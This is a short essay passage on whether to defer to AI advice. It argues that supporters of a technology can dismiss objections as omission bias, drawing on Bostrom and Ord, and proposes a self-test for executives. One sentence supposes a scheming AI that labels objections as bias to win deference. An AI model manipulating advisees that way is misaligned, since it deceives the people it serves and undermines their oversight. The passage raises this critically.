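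Anyone who wants a new technology to succeed can accuse its opponents of bias. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, for example, argues that omission bias probably makes people give too much weight to the harms of introducing drugs and other methods of improving thinking. Doctors who took such drugs might sleep badly, but they might also concentrate better, and patients could suffer if their doctors didn't take the drugs. People selling a useless or dangerous drug could make the same argument. An executive whose company would profit from deferring to an AI can describe every objection as omission bias, and so can a scheming AI that has been asked for advice.

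Bostrom and Ord note that their opponents could accuse them of a bias in favour of the new. Supporters of deference may also be biased, in favour of acting or of whatever makes their company money. They can test themselves by imagining that someone else benefits. An executive who wants to defer could ask whether a rival should defer to an AI that had passed the same tests, if the rival would get the profits and the executive's company would share the risk. If the answer is no, the executive should explain what makes the company's own AI safer.
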